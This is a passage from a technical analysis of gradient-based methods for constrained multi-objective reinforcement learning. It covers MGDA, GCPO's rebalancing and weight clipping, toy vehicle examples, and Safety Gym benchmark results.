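Engineers noticed the scaling problem separately. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* proposes a variant that handles scaling using the objectives' second derivatives, or estimates of them. LibMTL, a software library for multi-task learning, lets users normalise the gradients before MGDA combines them, though it doesn't do so by default.

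### Gradient rebalancing

Gradient rebalancing divides each gradient by its squared length and then computes the MGDA weights for the results:

$$g_R^N=\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|^2},\qquad g_C^N=\frac{g_C}{\|g_C\|^2}.$$

This turns every length into its reciprocal, so the longer gradient becomes the shorter one. In the original example, $g_R^N$ is still $(1,0)$, but $g_C^N$ is $(-0.1,\,0.2)$. The formula now gives return a weight of 0.12, and the step is

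$$\Delta^N=0.12\,(1,0)+0.88\,(-0.1,\,0.2)=(0.032,\;0.176).$$

Return rises by 0.032 and cost falls by 0.64. These improvements are in the ratio 1 to 20, as are the squared lengths of $g_R$ and $g_C$. The two ratios are equal whenever the weight is strictly between 0 and 1, by the second half of Theorem 4.2.

Rebalancing swaps the weights 0.88 and 0.12. This happens in general, because replacing the two gradient lengths with their reciprocals gives a triangle of the same shape with its two sides exchanged. The rebalanced step is 37 degrees from $g_C$ and 80 degrees from $g_R$, the mirror image of MGDA's step. It therefore leans towards the longer gradient by exactly as much as MGDA's step leans towards the shorter one.

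It also reverses the dependence on units. The table shows how many collisions each update removes per unit of return gained, at the same policy.

| Update | Collisions counted singly | Collisions counted in tens |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 1 | 10 |
| Each gradient divided by its length | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Each gradient divided by its squared length (rebalancing) | 20 | 2 |

Counting cost in tens makes MGDA put ten times as much emphasis on cost, and makes the rebalanced update put a tenth as much. The usual normalisation divides each gradient by its length, so the step bisects the angle between the gradients and its direction doesn't depend on the units.

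Zhou and colleagues prefer the squared length because they want the agent to work harder on whichever objective is further from its optimum, and they take a longer gradient as a sign of that distance. But gradient length also depends on the units. When collisions are counted singly, $g_C$ is longer and cost appears further from its optimum, but counting them in tens makes $g_R$ longer, so return appears further from its optimum under the same policy. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) projects gradients to remove the conflict but keeps each one's influence proportional to its length, so a change of units would alter that influence too.

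Rebalancing does not help the racing vehicle from the earlier example. It multiplies each gradient by a positive number, so gradients that point in opposite directions still do, and some weighted average of them is still zero. The vehicle's return is $4-(\theta-2)^2$ at speed $\theta$, and its cost is $(\theta-1)^2$ above speed 1. At speed 1.8, the cost is 0.64, well over the limit of 0.25, and the gradients are $g_R=0.4$ and $g_C=-1.6$. Rebalancing changes them to 2.5 and $-0.625$, which cancel with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the vehicle stays at 1.8.

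This also means that the paper's Lemma 4.1 is too strong. According to the lemma, if a policy is not Pareto-optimal, $\Delta^N$ improves at least one objective without harming the other. But when a policy's gradients are opposed, $\Delta^N$ is zero and improves neither objective, even if nearby policies dominate that policy through second-order effects. The lemma holds for policies that are not Pareto-stationary.

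### A cost gradient close to zero

Rebalancing helps most when a policy is too cautious and its cost gradient is tiny, as long as the two gradients are not opposed. Suppose $g_R=(1,0)$ and $g_C=(0,\,0.01)$. MGDA puts nearly all its weight on cost, so its step is about $(0.0001,\,0.01)$, and each objective improves by about 0.0001. The rebalanced cost gradient is $(0,100)$, and the step becomes about $(1,\,0.01)$. Cost still falls by about 0.0001, but return now rises by about 1, about ten thousand times as much as before.

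Rebalancing can still increase return when the gradients partly conflict. As $g_C$ shrinks, the gain in return approaches the squared sine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.8 at 117 degrees and zero at 180 degrees, as in the racer's situation. So rebalancing can get a nearly parked car moving if some change to its policy would increase return without raising cost, at least to first order.

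Dividing the gradient by its length doesn't work for the car in the original example, because its cost gradient is exactly zero and zero divided by zero is undefined. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids the error, but the result is then a zero vector, and MGDA stops as before.

*Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Le and Ta, 2024) addresses this case more directly. It studies teams of agents with different rewards, where zero gradients are common because one agent's actions may have no effect on another's reward. It shows that adding a single constant objective stops MGDA permanently, whatever the other objectives are. It also notes that normalising the gradients to equal length helps somewhat but has little theoretical support within MGDA.

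Le and Ta's own method, MGDA++, ignores every gradient shorter than a chosen threshold and applies MGDA to the rest. They tested it on two convex objectives, each flat across part of the plane. MGDA got stuck at points where one objective could not improve further but the other still could, and switching to the Adam optimiser didn't help. MGDA++ reached points that no other point dominates, and Le and Ta prove that it does so for any two smooth convex objectives.

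In the vehicle example, MGDA++ with a threshold of 0.1 would ignore the zero cost gradient at speed 0 and follow $g_R$. With small steps, the vehicle would accelerate to about 1.05, where the cost gradient reaches the threshold and opposes $g_R$. Its return would rise from 0 to about 3.1. The limit allows speed 1.5 and a return of 3.75, but MGDA++ doesn't use the limit. It also leaves the racer where it is, since neither of the racer's gradients is short enough to ignore.

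### Weight clipping

An update that never lowers return can't bring the racer back within the cost limit. Zhou and colleagues considered a recovery step, which would reduce cost alone whenever the policy breaks the limit, but rejected it as inefficient. They argue that it could make the agent too cautious to explore, and that it leaves return out of the update even when return and cost don't conflict.

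Instead they cap the weight on return. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the update uses $\min(t,\beta^N)$ in place of the rebalanced weight $\beta^N$, and cost gets the remainder. They call this gradient perturbation and say that the clipping in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave them the idea. In the two-gradient example, where $\beta^N=0.12$, it has the following effects per unit of step size:

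| Cap on the return weight | Change in return | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 or more | +0.032 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | −0.045 | 0.85 |
| 0 | −0.100 | 1.00 |

With any cap below about 0.09, the update gives up return in order to lower cost faster. A cap of zero gives the recovery step, so clipping can produce any update between the recovery step and the rebalanced one.

GCPO adjusts $t$ during training. It lowers $t$ by a fixed amount if cost improves too little in an iteration, and raises it by the same amount if return hasn't improved for a certain number of epochs. Zhou and colleagues call this a heuristic. They present clipping as a response to a violated constraint, so the limit $d$ presumably helps determine when an improvement in cost is too small.

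Clipping is the only one of GCPO's two corrections that can move a policy off a stationary point where the gradients point in opposite directions. At speed 1.8, the rebalanced gradients cancel when the return weight is 0.2. Capping that weight at 0.1 gives a step of $0.1\times2.5-0.9\times0.625\approx-0.31$, so the vehicle slows down. Return then falls at a rate of 0.125 and cost at a rate of 0.5.

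Getting the vehicle to stop in the right place is harder. At any speed $\theta$ between 1 and 2, the rebalanced gradients cancel with a return weight of $2-\theta$, so a cap of 0.1 affects only speeds below 1.9. A vehicle at 1.95, with a cost of about 0.9, doesn't move until the cap drops below 0.05. A vehicle at 1.8 slows down, which increases $2-\theta$, so the cap cuts the return weight by more and more. Unless $t$ rises first, the vehicle passes the best feasible speed of 1.5 and continues to the edge of the region where cost is flat.

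Clipping the ordinary MGDA weight would work better here. That weight is $\theta-1$, so a cap of $t$ affects every speed above $1+t$, and the vehicle slows to $1+t$ and stays there, which is 1.5 for a cap of 0.5. Rebalancing reverses the weights, which turns a stable stopping point into an unstable one.

GCPO can stop the vehicle at 1.5 if $t$ rises to at least 0.5 when the cost reaches the limit. If $t$ rises too late, the vehicle ends up slower than it needs to be, at a point where the gradients again oppose each other. A cap on the return weight can't speed it up, but a cap on the cost weight could, and Zhou and colleagues note that their theorem about clipping also holds with return and cost exchanged. This is one made-up problem with a single parameter, so it is weak evidence against GCPO, which did better in its own experiments with both corrections than with either alone. But it shows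 that a good result depends on the rule for changing $t$.

### The bound on cost improvement

Theorem 4.3 of Zhou and colleagues gives a lower bound on how much one clipped update reduces cost. The first-order part is easy to derive. When the cap is active, the update direction is $t\,g_R^N+(1-t)\,g_C^N$. Cost falls at a rate equal to the dot product of this direction with $g_C$. Since $g_C^N\cdot g_C=1$, the rate is

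$$t\,\frac{g_R\cdot g_C}{\|g_R\|^2}+(1-t)\;=\;1-t\left(1-\frac{g_C\cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\right).$$

In the two-gradient example this is $1-3t$, which gives the values 0.64, 0.85 and 1 in the table above.

Under conflict, $g_C\cdot g_R$ is negative, so the bracket is greater than 1 and the rate falls as $t$ rises. The theorem is printed with the opposite claim, that the bound is "strictly positive related to t". The bound could rise with $t$ only if $g_C\cdot g_R$ were greater than $\|g_R\|^2$, but then the rebalanced weight on return is already zero and clipping has no effect. So whenever clipping has an effect, a lower cap makes cost fall faster.

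The error seems to be only in the wording. GCPO lowers $t$ when cost improves too slowly, which matches the formula but is the opposite of what the sentence implies.

The full bound multiplies this rate by the step size and subtracts a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty is the largest divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state, times a constant $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the new policy's actions depart from the old policy's average outcome, in the state where they depart most. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 40,000 times $\epsilon$. For a smooth policy the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, so a small enough step guarantees a fall in cost, but that step may have to be very small. The theorem also covers only one update, so it doesn't show that a run of GCPO ends within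 the limit.

### Sampled gradients

All of these calculations use exact gradients, while a real agent estimates them from a limited number of runs. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* used sampled gradients in MGDA and proved that the resulting algorithm converges under certain assumptions. Liu and Vicente then showed that the update direction MGDA computes from sampled gradients is biased, even if each gradient estimate is correct on average.

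The bias arises because the weight is a nonlinear function of the gradients, which appear in both the numerator and denominator of its formula. The average of the weights from many samples therefore differs from the weight computed from the average gradients. Each weight also depends on the noise in the gradients it multiplies.

Noise in the gradient estimates can move a policy off a stationary point, but not reliably in the direction the designer wants. At speed 1.8, the vehicle's true gradients are $g_R = 0.4$ and $g_C = -1.6$, so the true MGDA step is zero. If each estimate of $g_C$ is off by $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability, the estimate is either 0.4 or $-3.6$. In the first case both gradients are 0.4, and the step is $+0.4$. In the second they are opposed, and the step is zero. The average step is therefore $+0.2$, and the vehicle drifts to a higher speed and a higher cost. If the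 estimate of $g_R$ also has independent noise of the same size, the average step becomes $-0.3$ and the vehicle slows down.

Larger batches reduce the bias. Liu and Vicente measured it on a problem with four parameters and two objectives, each a sum of 3,000 terms, drawing 10,000 batches of each size. The bias fell as the batches grew and disappeared when a batch contained every term. Their convergence proof requires the estimates to become more accurate as the step size shrinks, which they achieve by increasing the batch size. In reinforcement learning, this would mean running the agent more times per update as training continues.

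In 2022, *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* proposed a remedy called MoCo. MoCo keeps a running average of each gradient, computes the weights from these averages, and adjusts the weights gradually instead of solving for them afresh each time. Much of the noise cancels before the nonlinear step, so the batches don't need to grow. On a toy problem with noise added to the gradients, MoCo reached the Pareto front from every starting point, while three earlier methods failed to reach it from some.

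MoCo's results in reinforcement learning were less clear. On MT10, a benchmark where one agent learns several robot tasks, MoCo had a success rate of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the existing method CAGrad. Adding MoCo's correction to CAGrad raised the rate to 0.86, but the standard errors were 0.045 and 0.022, so the difference could easily be due to chance. MoCo doesn't let the user choose its end point either, which the paper lists as a limitation.

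*PSMGD* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2024) compares convergence rates and reports that several later methods match MoCo's best rate for non-convex problems. Xu, Ju and colleagues observed that MGDA's weights change little over short stretches of training, so their own method recalculates them only every few steps. It averages each new set of weights with the old one to smooth out noise. Between recalculations, it optimises a single weighted objective, which greatly reduces the computation per step when there are many objectives. With only return and cost, it saves less computation, and weights that are a few steps old no longer guarantee that an update improves both.

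## A two-parameter example worked through

In the one-parameter vehicle example, MGDA could hardly move because nearly every speed was already a stopping point. With a second parameter, it can move further, and we can use simple geometry to find where it ends up from any starting point.

### The problem

Let $\theta=(x,y)$, where $x$ is a car's speed and $y$ is how much it weaves across its lane. A negative $x$ means reversing. With $a=(4,0)$, take

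$$J_R=8-\tfrac12\|\theta-a\|^2,\qquad C=\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2,\qquad d=0.5 .$$

Return peaks at 8 when the car drives at speed 4 without weaving. Cost is zero only when the car is parked at $(0,0)$, where the return is also zero. Weaving lowers return and raises cost.

The gradients are $g_R=a-\theta$, which points from the current parameters to $(4,0)$, and $g_C=-\theta$, which points to the origin. They point in opposite directions exactly when $\theta$ lies between those two points. The Pareto-optimal policies therefore form the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(4,0)$, including its ends.

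The cost limit allows any $\theta$ within distance 1 of the origin. The best feasible policy is $(1,0)$, the allowed point closest to $(4,0)$. It has a return of 3.5 and a cost of 0.5. At this point $g_R=(3,0)$ and $g_C=(-1,0)$. The multiplier is therefore 3, so a small increase in the limit would raise the best feasible return by about three times as much.

### Where MGDA ends

A weighted average of the two gradients is

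$$\beta(a-\theta)+(1-\beta)(-\theta)=\beta a-\theta .$$

As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $\beta a$ moves along the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(4,0)$. The average is therefore an arrow from the current policy to a point on the segment, and the shortest arrow leads to the nearest point. A step along it doesn't change which point is nearest, so MGDA moves the policy there in a straight line. With a step size of 0.1, each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and after 44 updates less than 1 percent of the original distance is left.

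Attouch, Garrigos and Goudou (2014), in *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions*, studied the limit of this method as the step size goes to zero. They note that the end point is never too far from the start and that in some cases it is the start's projection onto the Pareto set (the closest point in that set). This example is one of those cases.

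The table shows the end points from three starts, for MGDA and for gradient rebalancing (which divides each gradient by its squared length first).

| Start | MGDA ends at | Return | Cost | Rebalancing ends at | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 0) | 1.875 | 0.125 | (1.59, 0) | 5.10 | 1.26 |
| (3.5, 3) | (3.5, 0) | 7.875 | 6.125 | (2.41, 0) | 6.74 | 2.90 |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1.08, 0) | 3.75 | 0.59 |

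Starting from $(0.5,3)$, MGDA ends at a cautious policy that earns about half the reward possible within the cost limit. Starting from $(3.5,3)$, it ends at a policy with more than twelve times the permitted cost, and from $(-1,2)$ it ends at one that keeps the car parked.

In the first two runs, MGDA stops the weaving but doesn't change the speed $x$. Expanding the two formulas gives $J_R+C=4x$, and return rises by as much as cost falls, so $x$ stays the same. A run therefore ends within the limit if it starts with $x\le1$, and over it otherwise. MGDA reaches the best feasible policy only if the car's initial speed is exactly 1.

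### Fixed weights and other ways to avoid conflict

An equally weighted sum of return and negative cost has the gradient $a-2\theta$, which is zero only at $(2,0)$. Gradient ascent now ends there from any start, with a return of 6 but a cost of 2, four times the limit. With a weight $w$ on return and $1-w$ on cost, the end point is $(4w,0)$, so $w=\tfrac14$ gives the best feasible policy. Cost then has three times the weight of return, which matches the multiplier of 3.

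Some fixed weighting works here because the front curves outwards everywhere. Ye and Liu point out that weighted sums can't reach the parts of a front that curve inwards, while MGDA can, depending on where it starts.

Other methods for handling conflicting gradients also miss $(1,0)$. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) introduces CAGrad, which searches near the average gradient for the step that makes the smallest improvement across the objectives as large as possible. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss if the search stays close enough to the average gradient. The only such point in this example is $(2,0)$, so CAGrad also ends with a cost of 2.

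*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the formulas for PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and then averages the results. Starting from $(0.5,3)$, PCGrad moves straight towards $(2,0)$ until the gradients start to conflict at about $(1.11,\,1.79)$. Its path then curves and ends near $(1.53,\,0)$, where the cost is 1.17. None of these methods uses the limit, so avoiding conflict doesn't by itself produce a feasible policy.

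### What the corrections change

Rebalancing brings the three end points closer together, as the table shows, but all three are over the limit. In this problem, the squared length of $g_R$ is twice the shortfall in return ($8-J_R$), and the squared length of $g_C$ is twice the cost. Rebalancing makes the improvements in return and cost proportional to these squared lengths while its return weight is strictly between 0 and 1. The shortfall and the cost therefore shrink by the same percentage at each small step, so their ratio stays fixed, which explains the positions of the end points.

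The distances from $\theta$ to the origin and to $(4,0)$ therefore also keep a fixed ratio. From $(0.5,3)$, these distances are 3.04 and 4.61, a ratio of 0.66. The path ends at the point on the segment with the same ratio, where $x/(4-x)=0.66$ and so $x\approx1.59$. From $(-1,2)$, the rebalanced weight on return is initially 1, so $\theta$ first moves straight towards $(4,0)$ until it reaches $(0,1.6)$. It then follows a fixed-ratio path to $x\approx1.08$.

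Rebalancing can reach a feasible policy from a favourable starting point. From $(0.5,1)$, it ends near $(0.94,\,0)$, with a cost of 0.44 and a return of 3.32, whereas MGDA would end at $(0.5,0)$ with a return of only 1.875. But rebalancing does not take the cost limit into account, so it would have ended at the same policy even if a limit of 0.4 had made that policy infeasible.

Weight clipping can move the reckless policy at $(3.5,0)$. The rebalanced gradients there are $(2,0)$ and $(-0.286,\,0)$, and they cancel with a return weight of 0.125. If GCPO caps that weight at 0.05, the update becomes

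$$0.05\times2-0.95\times0.286\approx-0.171$$

in the $x$ direction, and the car slows down. Per unit of step size, cost falls at a rate of 0.6 and return at a rate of 0.086, so at first each unit of return given up saves seven units of cost. The exchange gets worse as the car slows. Going all the way to $(1,0)$ lowers cost by 5.625 and return by 4.375.

As in the vehicle example, the car stops at the best feasible policy only if the cap rises in time, here to at least 0.75. If the cap stays at 0.05, the car keeps slowing, and its updates grow because the rebalanced cost gradient has length $1/x$. With a step size of 0.1, one update from $x=0.1$ would take it to about $x=-0.85$, raising its cost from 0.005 to 0.36. Zhou and colleagues keep the step size constant in their heuristic, but they build GCPO on PPO, which discourages such large policy changes.

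### A cost that is flat at zero

So far every policy at which MGDA stops has been Pareto-optimal, even the parked car. One change to the cost removes this property. Suppose that small amounts of speed and weaving do no harm:

$$C=\tfrac12\max(0,\;\|\theta\|-1)^2 .$$

Every policy within distance 1 of the origin now has zero cost. The best of them is $(1,0)$, which returns 3.5. With the limit still at 0.5, the best feasible policy is $(2,0)$, which returns 6.

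From $(-1,2)$, the cost gradient points at the origin and is so short compared with $g_R$ that MGDA puts all its weight on cost. The car approaches the edge of the zero-cost region at about $(-0.45,\,0.89)$, where it is still reversing and weaving, with a return of about −2.3. MGDA stalls there although the return gradient has a length of 4.5. The start at $(0.5,3)$ also does worse, leading to about $(0.16,\,0.99)$ with a return of 0.16, down from 1.875.

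Both end points are only weakly Pareto-optimal, like the vehicle at speed 0. Attouch and colleagues prove that this can't happen when all the objectives are strictly convex, meaning they have no flat or straight stretches. Of the original and flat costs, only the original is strictly convex.

Rebalancing does much better on this version. From $(-1,2)$ it first puts all its weight on return and moves toward $(4,0)$. Once the gradients point in sufficiently different directions, it starts to reduce the cost and the shortfall in return by equal percentages. It ends near $(1.34,\,0)$, with a return of 4.46 and a cost of 0.06. This point is feasible and its return is far better than −2.3, though it leaves most of the cost allowance unused.

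### What the example leaves out

Even with smooth functions and exact gradients, how often each error occurs depends on where the runs start. In the original version, a quarter of MGDA's runs end within the limit if initial speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and five eighths do if they are spread evenly between −4 and 4. It is not obvious where the starting policies of real neural networks would fall on this scale.

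The example also assumes exact cost values. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that standard critic networks usually estimate returns and costs with large biases, which makes constraints hard to satisfy. For their constrained tasks, they switched to critics that predict several quantiles of the future total and averaged the predictions to reduce the bias. An agent with a biased critic could break the limit even if its update rule would work with exact values.

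### A published toy problem

Kim and colleagues illustrate their own method, CoMOGA, on a two-parameter problem in which avoiding gradient conflict helps. While the policy is within its limits, CoMOGA chooses steps that don't worsen any objective to first order. The task is to minimise two losses, $L_1$ and $L_2$, adapted from a problem by Liu and colleagues, subject to

$$x_1^2+0.3\,(x_2-10)^2\le10.5^2 .$$

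Where $x_2$ is positive, each loss contains the logarithm of a distance, which creates a narrow valley with very steep walls. Where $x_2$ is negative, each loss is close to a smooth bowl. The best trade-offs are in the smooth region, so a method that starts where $x_2$ is positive has to get past the valleys.

Kim and colleagues compared CoMOGA with an equally weighted sum of the losses from four starts, one of which, $(-10,0)$, violates the constraint. CoMOGA reached the set of best feasible trade-offs from all four. The weighted sum failed from some of them, including $(-10,\,7.5)$, and got stuck at a local optimum of $L_1$. They attribute this to the gradient of $L_1$ being much larger than that of $L_2$ from this start.

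At the start, the formulas make one gradient only about twice as long as the other. The imbalance becomes severe near $x_1=-5$, at the bottom of the $L_1$ valley, where the logarithm is extremely steep. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in their unconstrained version, where ordinary gradient descent got stuck in two of five runs. The point jumped back and forth between the valley walls and made no progress along the floor. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad reached the Pareto set from all five starts.

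A conflict-avoiding update can escape because the two losses have opposing gradients mainly along $x_1$. Between the valleys, both losses decrease slightly as $x_2$ decreases. Cancelling the opposing parts of the gradients leaves this small shared slope, which the large jumps obscure when the update uses the weighted sum.

This result shows that conflict can keep a weighted sum from reaching good trade-offs at all, whereas Zhou and colleagues criticise where MGDA stops once it reaches the Pareto set. Both claims can be true of the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that MGDA and PCGrad stopped as soon as they reached the Pareto set, at points that depended on where they started. By the printed formulas, that set runs from about $x_1=-7$ to $x_1=7$, slightly below $x_2=-8$. Kim and colleagues added a constraint that permits only the middle part, with $x_1$ between roughly −3 and 3. They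 didn't run MGDA on the constrained version, but nothing in its update would keep it from stopping at one of the forbidden ends.

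## The Safety Gym experiments

The evidence so far has come from algebra and small invented problems. Zhou and colleagues also used MGDA to train neural networks on six simulated robot tasks with a cost limit, and they base their claim on this experiment. The trained policies broke the limit on four tasks and earned very little reward on the other two. Most of these policies, though, resemble neither the parked car nor the record-breaking racer.

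### The tasks

The tasks come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite for testing whether agents can learn without doing too much damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the suite and the first results on it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Zhou and colleagues used its simplest robot, Point, which moves on a flat surface with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards.

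Each of the three tasks has two levels of difficulty. The robot receives a bonus for progress towards its target and a further reward when it gets there, after which a new target appears. On any step where it does something unsafe, it incurs a cost of 1.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost at level 1 | What level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Driving to a marked area | Entering hazard zones | More hazard zones, fragile vases |
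| Button | Pressing the highlighted button | Entering hazard zones, touching moving obstacles, pressing a wrong button | More hazard zones and moving obstacles |
| Push | Pushing a box into a marked area | Entering hazard zones | More hazard zones, pillars |

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. The cost limit is 25, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot that drives straight at its targets goes far over this limit. Robots trained with TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, took between 47 and 213 unsafe steps per episode, depending on the task.

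Zhou and colleagues compared seven methods: TRPO and PPO, which both ignore cost, a Lagrangian version of each, CPO, MGDA and their own GCPO. They trained each method five times per task with different random seeds, then tested it on 100 episodes for each of five new seeds. Each training run had 10 million steps. (They describe this as 1,000 episodes of 10,000 steps, but since Safety Gym episodes have 1,000 steps, their "episodes" are probably batches of ten.)

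### MGDA's six results

The table gives the average cost and return in the final tests. It includes TRPO to show how much return an agent can get when it ignores cost.

| Task | MGDA cost | MGDA return | GCPO cost | GCPO return | TRPO cost | TRPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 40.15 | 25.61 | 23.12 | 21.86 | 56.14 | 25.12 |
| Goal 2 | 60.91 | 7.31 | 20.84 | 8.39 | 213.17 | 23.58 |
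| Button 1 | 54.62 | 6.02 | 22.67 | 9.38 | 138.36 | 25.83 |
| Button 2 | 11.20 | 1.99 | 23.83 | 6.44 | 172.61 | 25.59 |
| Push 1 | 16.93 | 0.80 | 17.17 | 2.39 | 47.11 | 7.90 |
| Push 2 | 29.77 | 0.89 | 20.92 | 2.98 | 75.16 | 4.69 |

GCPO kept to the limit on all six tasks, and MGDA only on Button 2 and Push 1.

Goal 1 is the clearest example of a policy that earns a high return but violates the constraint. MGDA had the highest return of all seven methods, but its cost was 61 percent over the limit of 25. Its cost was still lower than that of TRPO, PPO and CPO. The policy is a very good compromise between return and cost, but it doesn't meet the limit the designer set.

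Button 2 is the closest example of a robot staying safe by not moving. MGDA's cost was less than half the limit, and its return was less than a third of GCPO's. The robot did move, since it still had about 11 unsafe steps per episode and earned a little reward.

In Push 1, MGDA's return was a third of GCPO's, but its cost was only 0.24 lower. The robot took nearly the same risks under both methods, so caution doesn't explain MGDA's low return here.

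On the remaining three tasks, MGDA broke the limit and earned less than GCPO, which stayed within it. These policies resemble the delivery robot that weaves through pedestrians. So both errors appear in the results, as Zhou and colleagues say, but each has only one clear example.

### Was MGDA on the Pareto front?

GCPO had a higher return and a lower cost than MGDA on Goal 2, Button 1 and Push 2. CPO also beat MGDA on both measures on Goal 2, as did TRPO-Lagrangian on Button 1 and all three of the other constrained methods on Push 2.

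If each of these MGDA results came from a single policy, that policy could not be globally Pareto-optimal. This wouldn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who use "Pareto-optimal" in the local sense. But it would change the diagnosis, because adding the limit to MGDA would help a policy at the wrong point on the front, and a policy far below the front has a different problem.

However, each result is an average over several training runs, and an average of Pareto-optimal policies can lie below the front. On Goal 2, for example, some MGDA runs could have ended with a parked robot and others with a robot that drives like TRPO's. If a parked robot incurs zero cost, a mixture of the two with MGDA's average cost of 60.91 would have a return of about 6.7, close to MGDA's actual return of 7.31. Each run could therefore have made only one of the two errors in the claim, even though the average looks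 like a policy that makes both.

A split of this kind doesn't explain the results on the other two tasks. A mixture of parking and TRPO with the same average cost as MGDA would earn about 10.2 on Button 1, where MGDA earned 6.02, and about 1.9 on Push 2, where MGDA earned 0.89. Unless the averages are very inaccurate, at least one MGDA run on each of these tasks did worse than choosing at random between parking and ignoring the cost.

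By the same calculation, GCPO's policy on Push 1 is far from the best feasible one. A robot that followed TRPO's policy in 53 percent of episodes and stayed still in the rest would have an average cost of 25 and an average return of about 4.2, compared with GCPO's return of 2.39. Nobody would want a robot that behaves this way, but the mixture is feasible because the constraint applies only to average cost.

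### Why MGDA might end below the front

MGDA may have stopped at a poor stationary point, which the theory allows for neural networks. Or it may still have been improving when training ended, since its steps can become tiny well before they reach zero. More training would help only in the second case.

Estimating the length of the update direction $\Delta$ from a large batch of episodes at the end of training would help to tell these apart. A clearly nonzero length would indicate unfinished training, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it. Their experiments therefore show where MGDA was after 10 million steps, which may not be where it would have stopped.

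Chance is also a possible explanation. The results tables give no standard deviations, although the learning curves have bands of one standard deviation. Experiments on similar tasks suggest that differences between seeds can be large. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a return of 6.76 ± 6.39 over five seeds for one method, on what appears to be a version of the Goal task with several constraints. The paper's own method had a much smaller spread on the same task, with a return of 16.74 ± 2.05.

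If the larger figure is a standard deviation, the average of five such runs has a standard error of about 2.9. GCPO's lead over MGDA in return on Goal 2 is only 1.08, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost, 40 unsafe steps per episode, is harder to attribute to chance. CPO's return on this task was also about twice MGDA's, at almost the same cost. These comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same five MGDA runs, and if those runs were unlucky, MGDA would look bad against every other method.

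### Removing one correction at a time

Zhou and colleagues also tested GCPO with its two corrections switched off one at a time. Removing gradient rebalancing leaves MGDA with weight clipping, and removing clipping leaves MGDA applied to the rebalanced gradients.

| Task | Clipping only: cost | Clipping only: return | Rebalancing only: cost | Rebalancing only: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 30.80 | 13.21 | 45.22 | 17.89 |
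| Goal 2 | 50.57 | 1.51 | 42.49 | 2.23 |
| Button 1 | 35.29 | 5.94 | 52.05 | 3.90 |
| Button 2 | 17.21 | 2.18 | 54.74 | 3.50 |
| Push 1 | 8.89 | 0.75 | 31.11 | 1.36 |
| Push 2 | 17.75 | 1.61 | 28.77 | 2.25 |

With rebalancing only, the agent broke the limit on all six tasks. This fits the theory, because rebalancing doesn't use the limit. Rebalancing also raised return by 70 percent or more on Button 2 and Push 1, where plain MGDA had earned so little, and this fits the theory too. But cost also rose, to about five times MGDA's level on Button 2.

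The result on Goal 1 is harder to explain. Rebalancing alone did worse than plain MGDA on both measures, with a higher cost and a much lower return, so the two methods did not simply reach different points on the Pareto front.

Clipping is meant to give up some return for lower cost. Used alone, it lowered cost on five of the six tasks compared with plain MGDA, and lowered return on four. The agent stayed within the cost limit on Button 2, Push 1 and Push 2, but its returns on those tasks were low, between 0.75 and 2.18.

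On Goal 2, clipping alone left the agent at twice the cost limit with almost no return. In theory, it should have been able to do better, since the update only reduces cost when the return weight is capped at zero. The rule for adjusting the cap may explain the result. It lowers the cap when progress on cost is slow and raises it when return stalls, so the two adjustments could partly cancel for an agent that is failing at both.

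Zhou and colleagues conclude that clipping alone performs much better overall than rebalancing alone. This conclusion depends on their rule of ranking feasible policies above infeasible ones. Rebalancing alone had the higher return on five of the six tasks.

With both corrections, GCPO had a higher return than either reduced version on every task. On Goal 1, Goal 2 and Button 1 it also had a lower cost than both. The theory doesn't predict such a large benefit from combining the two corrections, and in the one-parameter vehicle example clipping worked better without rebalancing.

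GCPO's learning curves suggest a possible reason. Zhou and colleagues report that return rises quickly early in training and then clearly declines, and they attribute the decline to clipping. Perhaps rebalancing helps the robot learn the task first, and clipping then makes a competent policy safer. A robot that becomes cautious before it can find its target may never learn to find it. The ablation doesn't test this explanation; a test would require switching the corrections on at different times.

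### Doubling the limit

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the cost limit from 25 to 50 and compared GCPO with the two Lagrangian methods. Each entry gives cost, then return.

| Task | GCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 40.68 / 25.29 | 28.01 / 24.57 | 26.12 / 25.11 |
| Goal 2 | 48.41 / 16.38 | 50.15 / 8.72 | 63.02 / 4.73 |
| Button 1 | 46.57 / 14.66 | 48.97 / 12.90 | 73.15 / 10.65 |
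| Button 2 | 48.81 / 13.89 | 69.21 / 7.27 | 62.02 / 4.14 |
| Push 1 | 44.71 / 4.15 | 44.72 / 6.13 | 33.62 / 3.67 |
| Push 2 | 43.03 / 2.52 | 54.41 / 2.09 | 41.74 / 1.62 |

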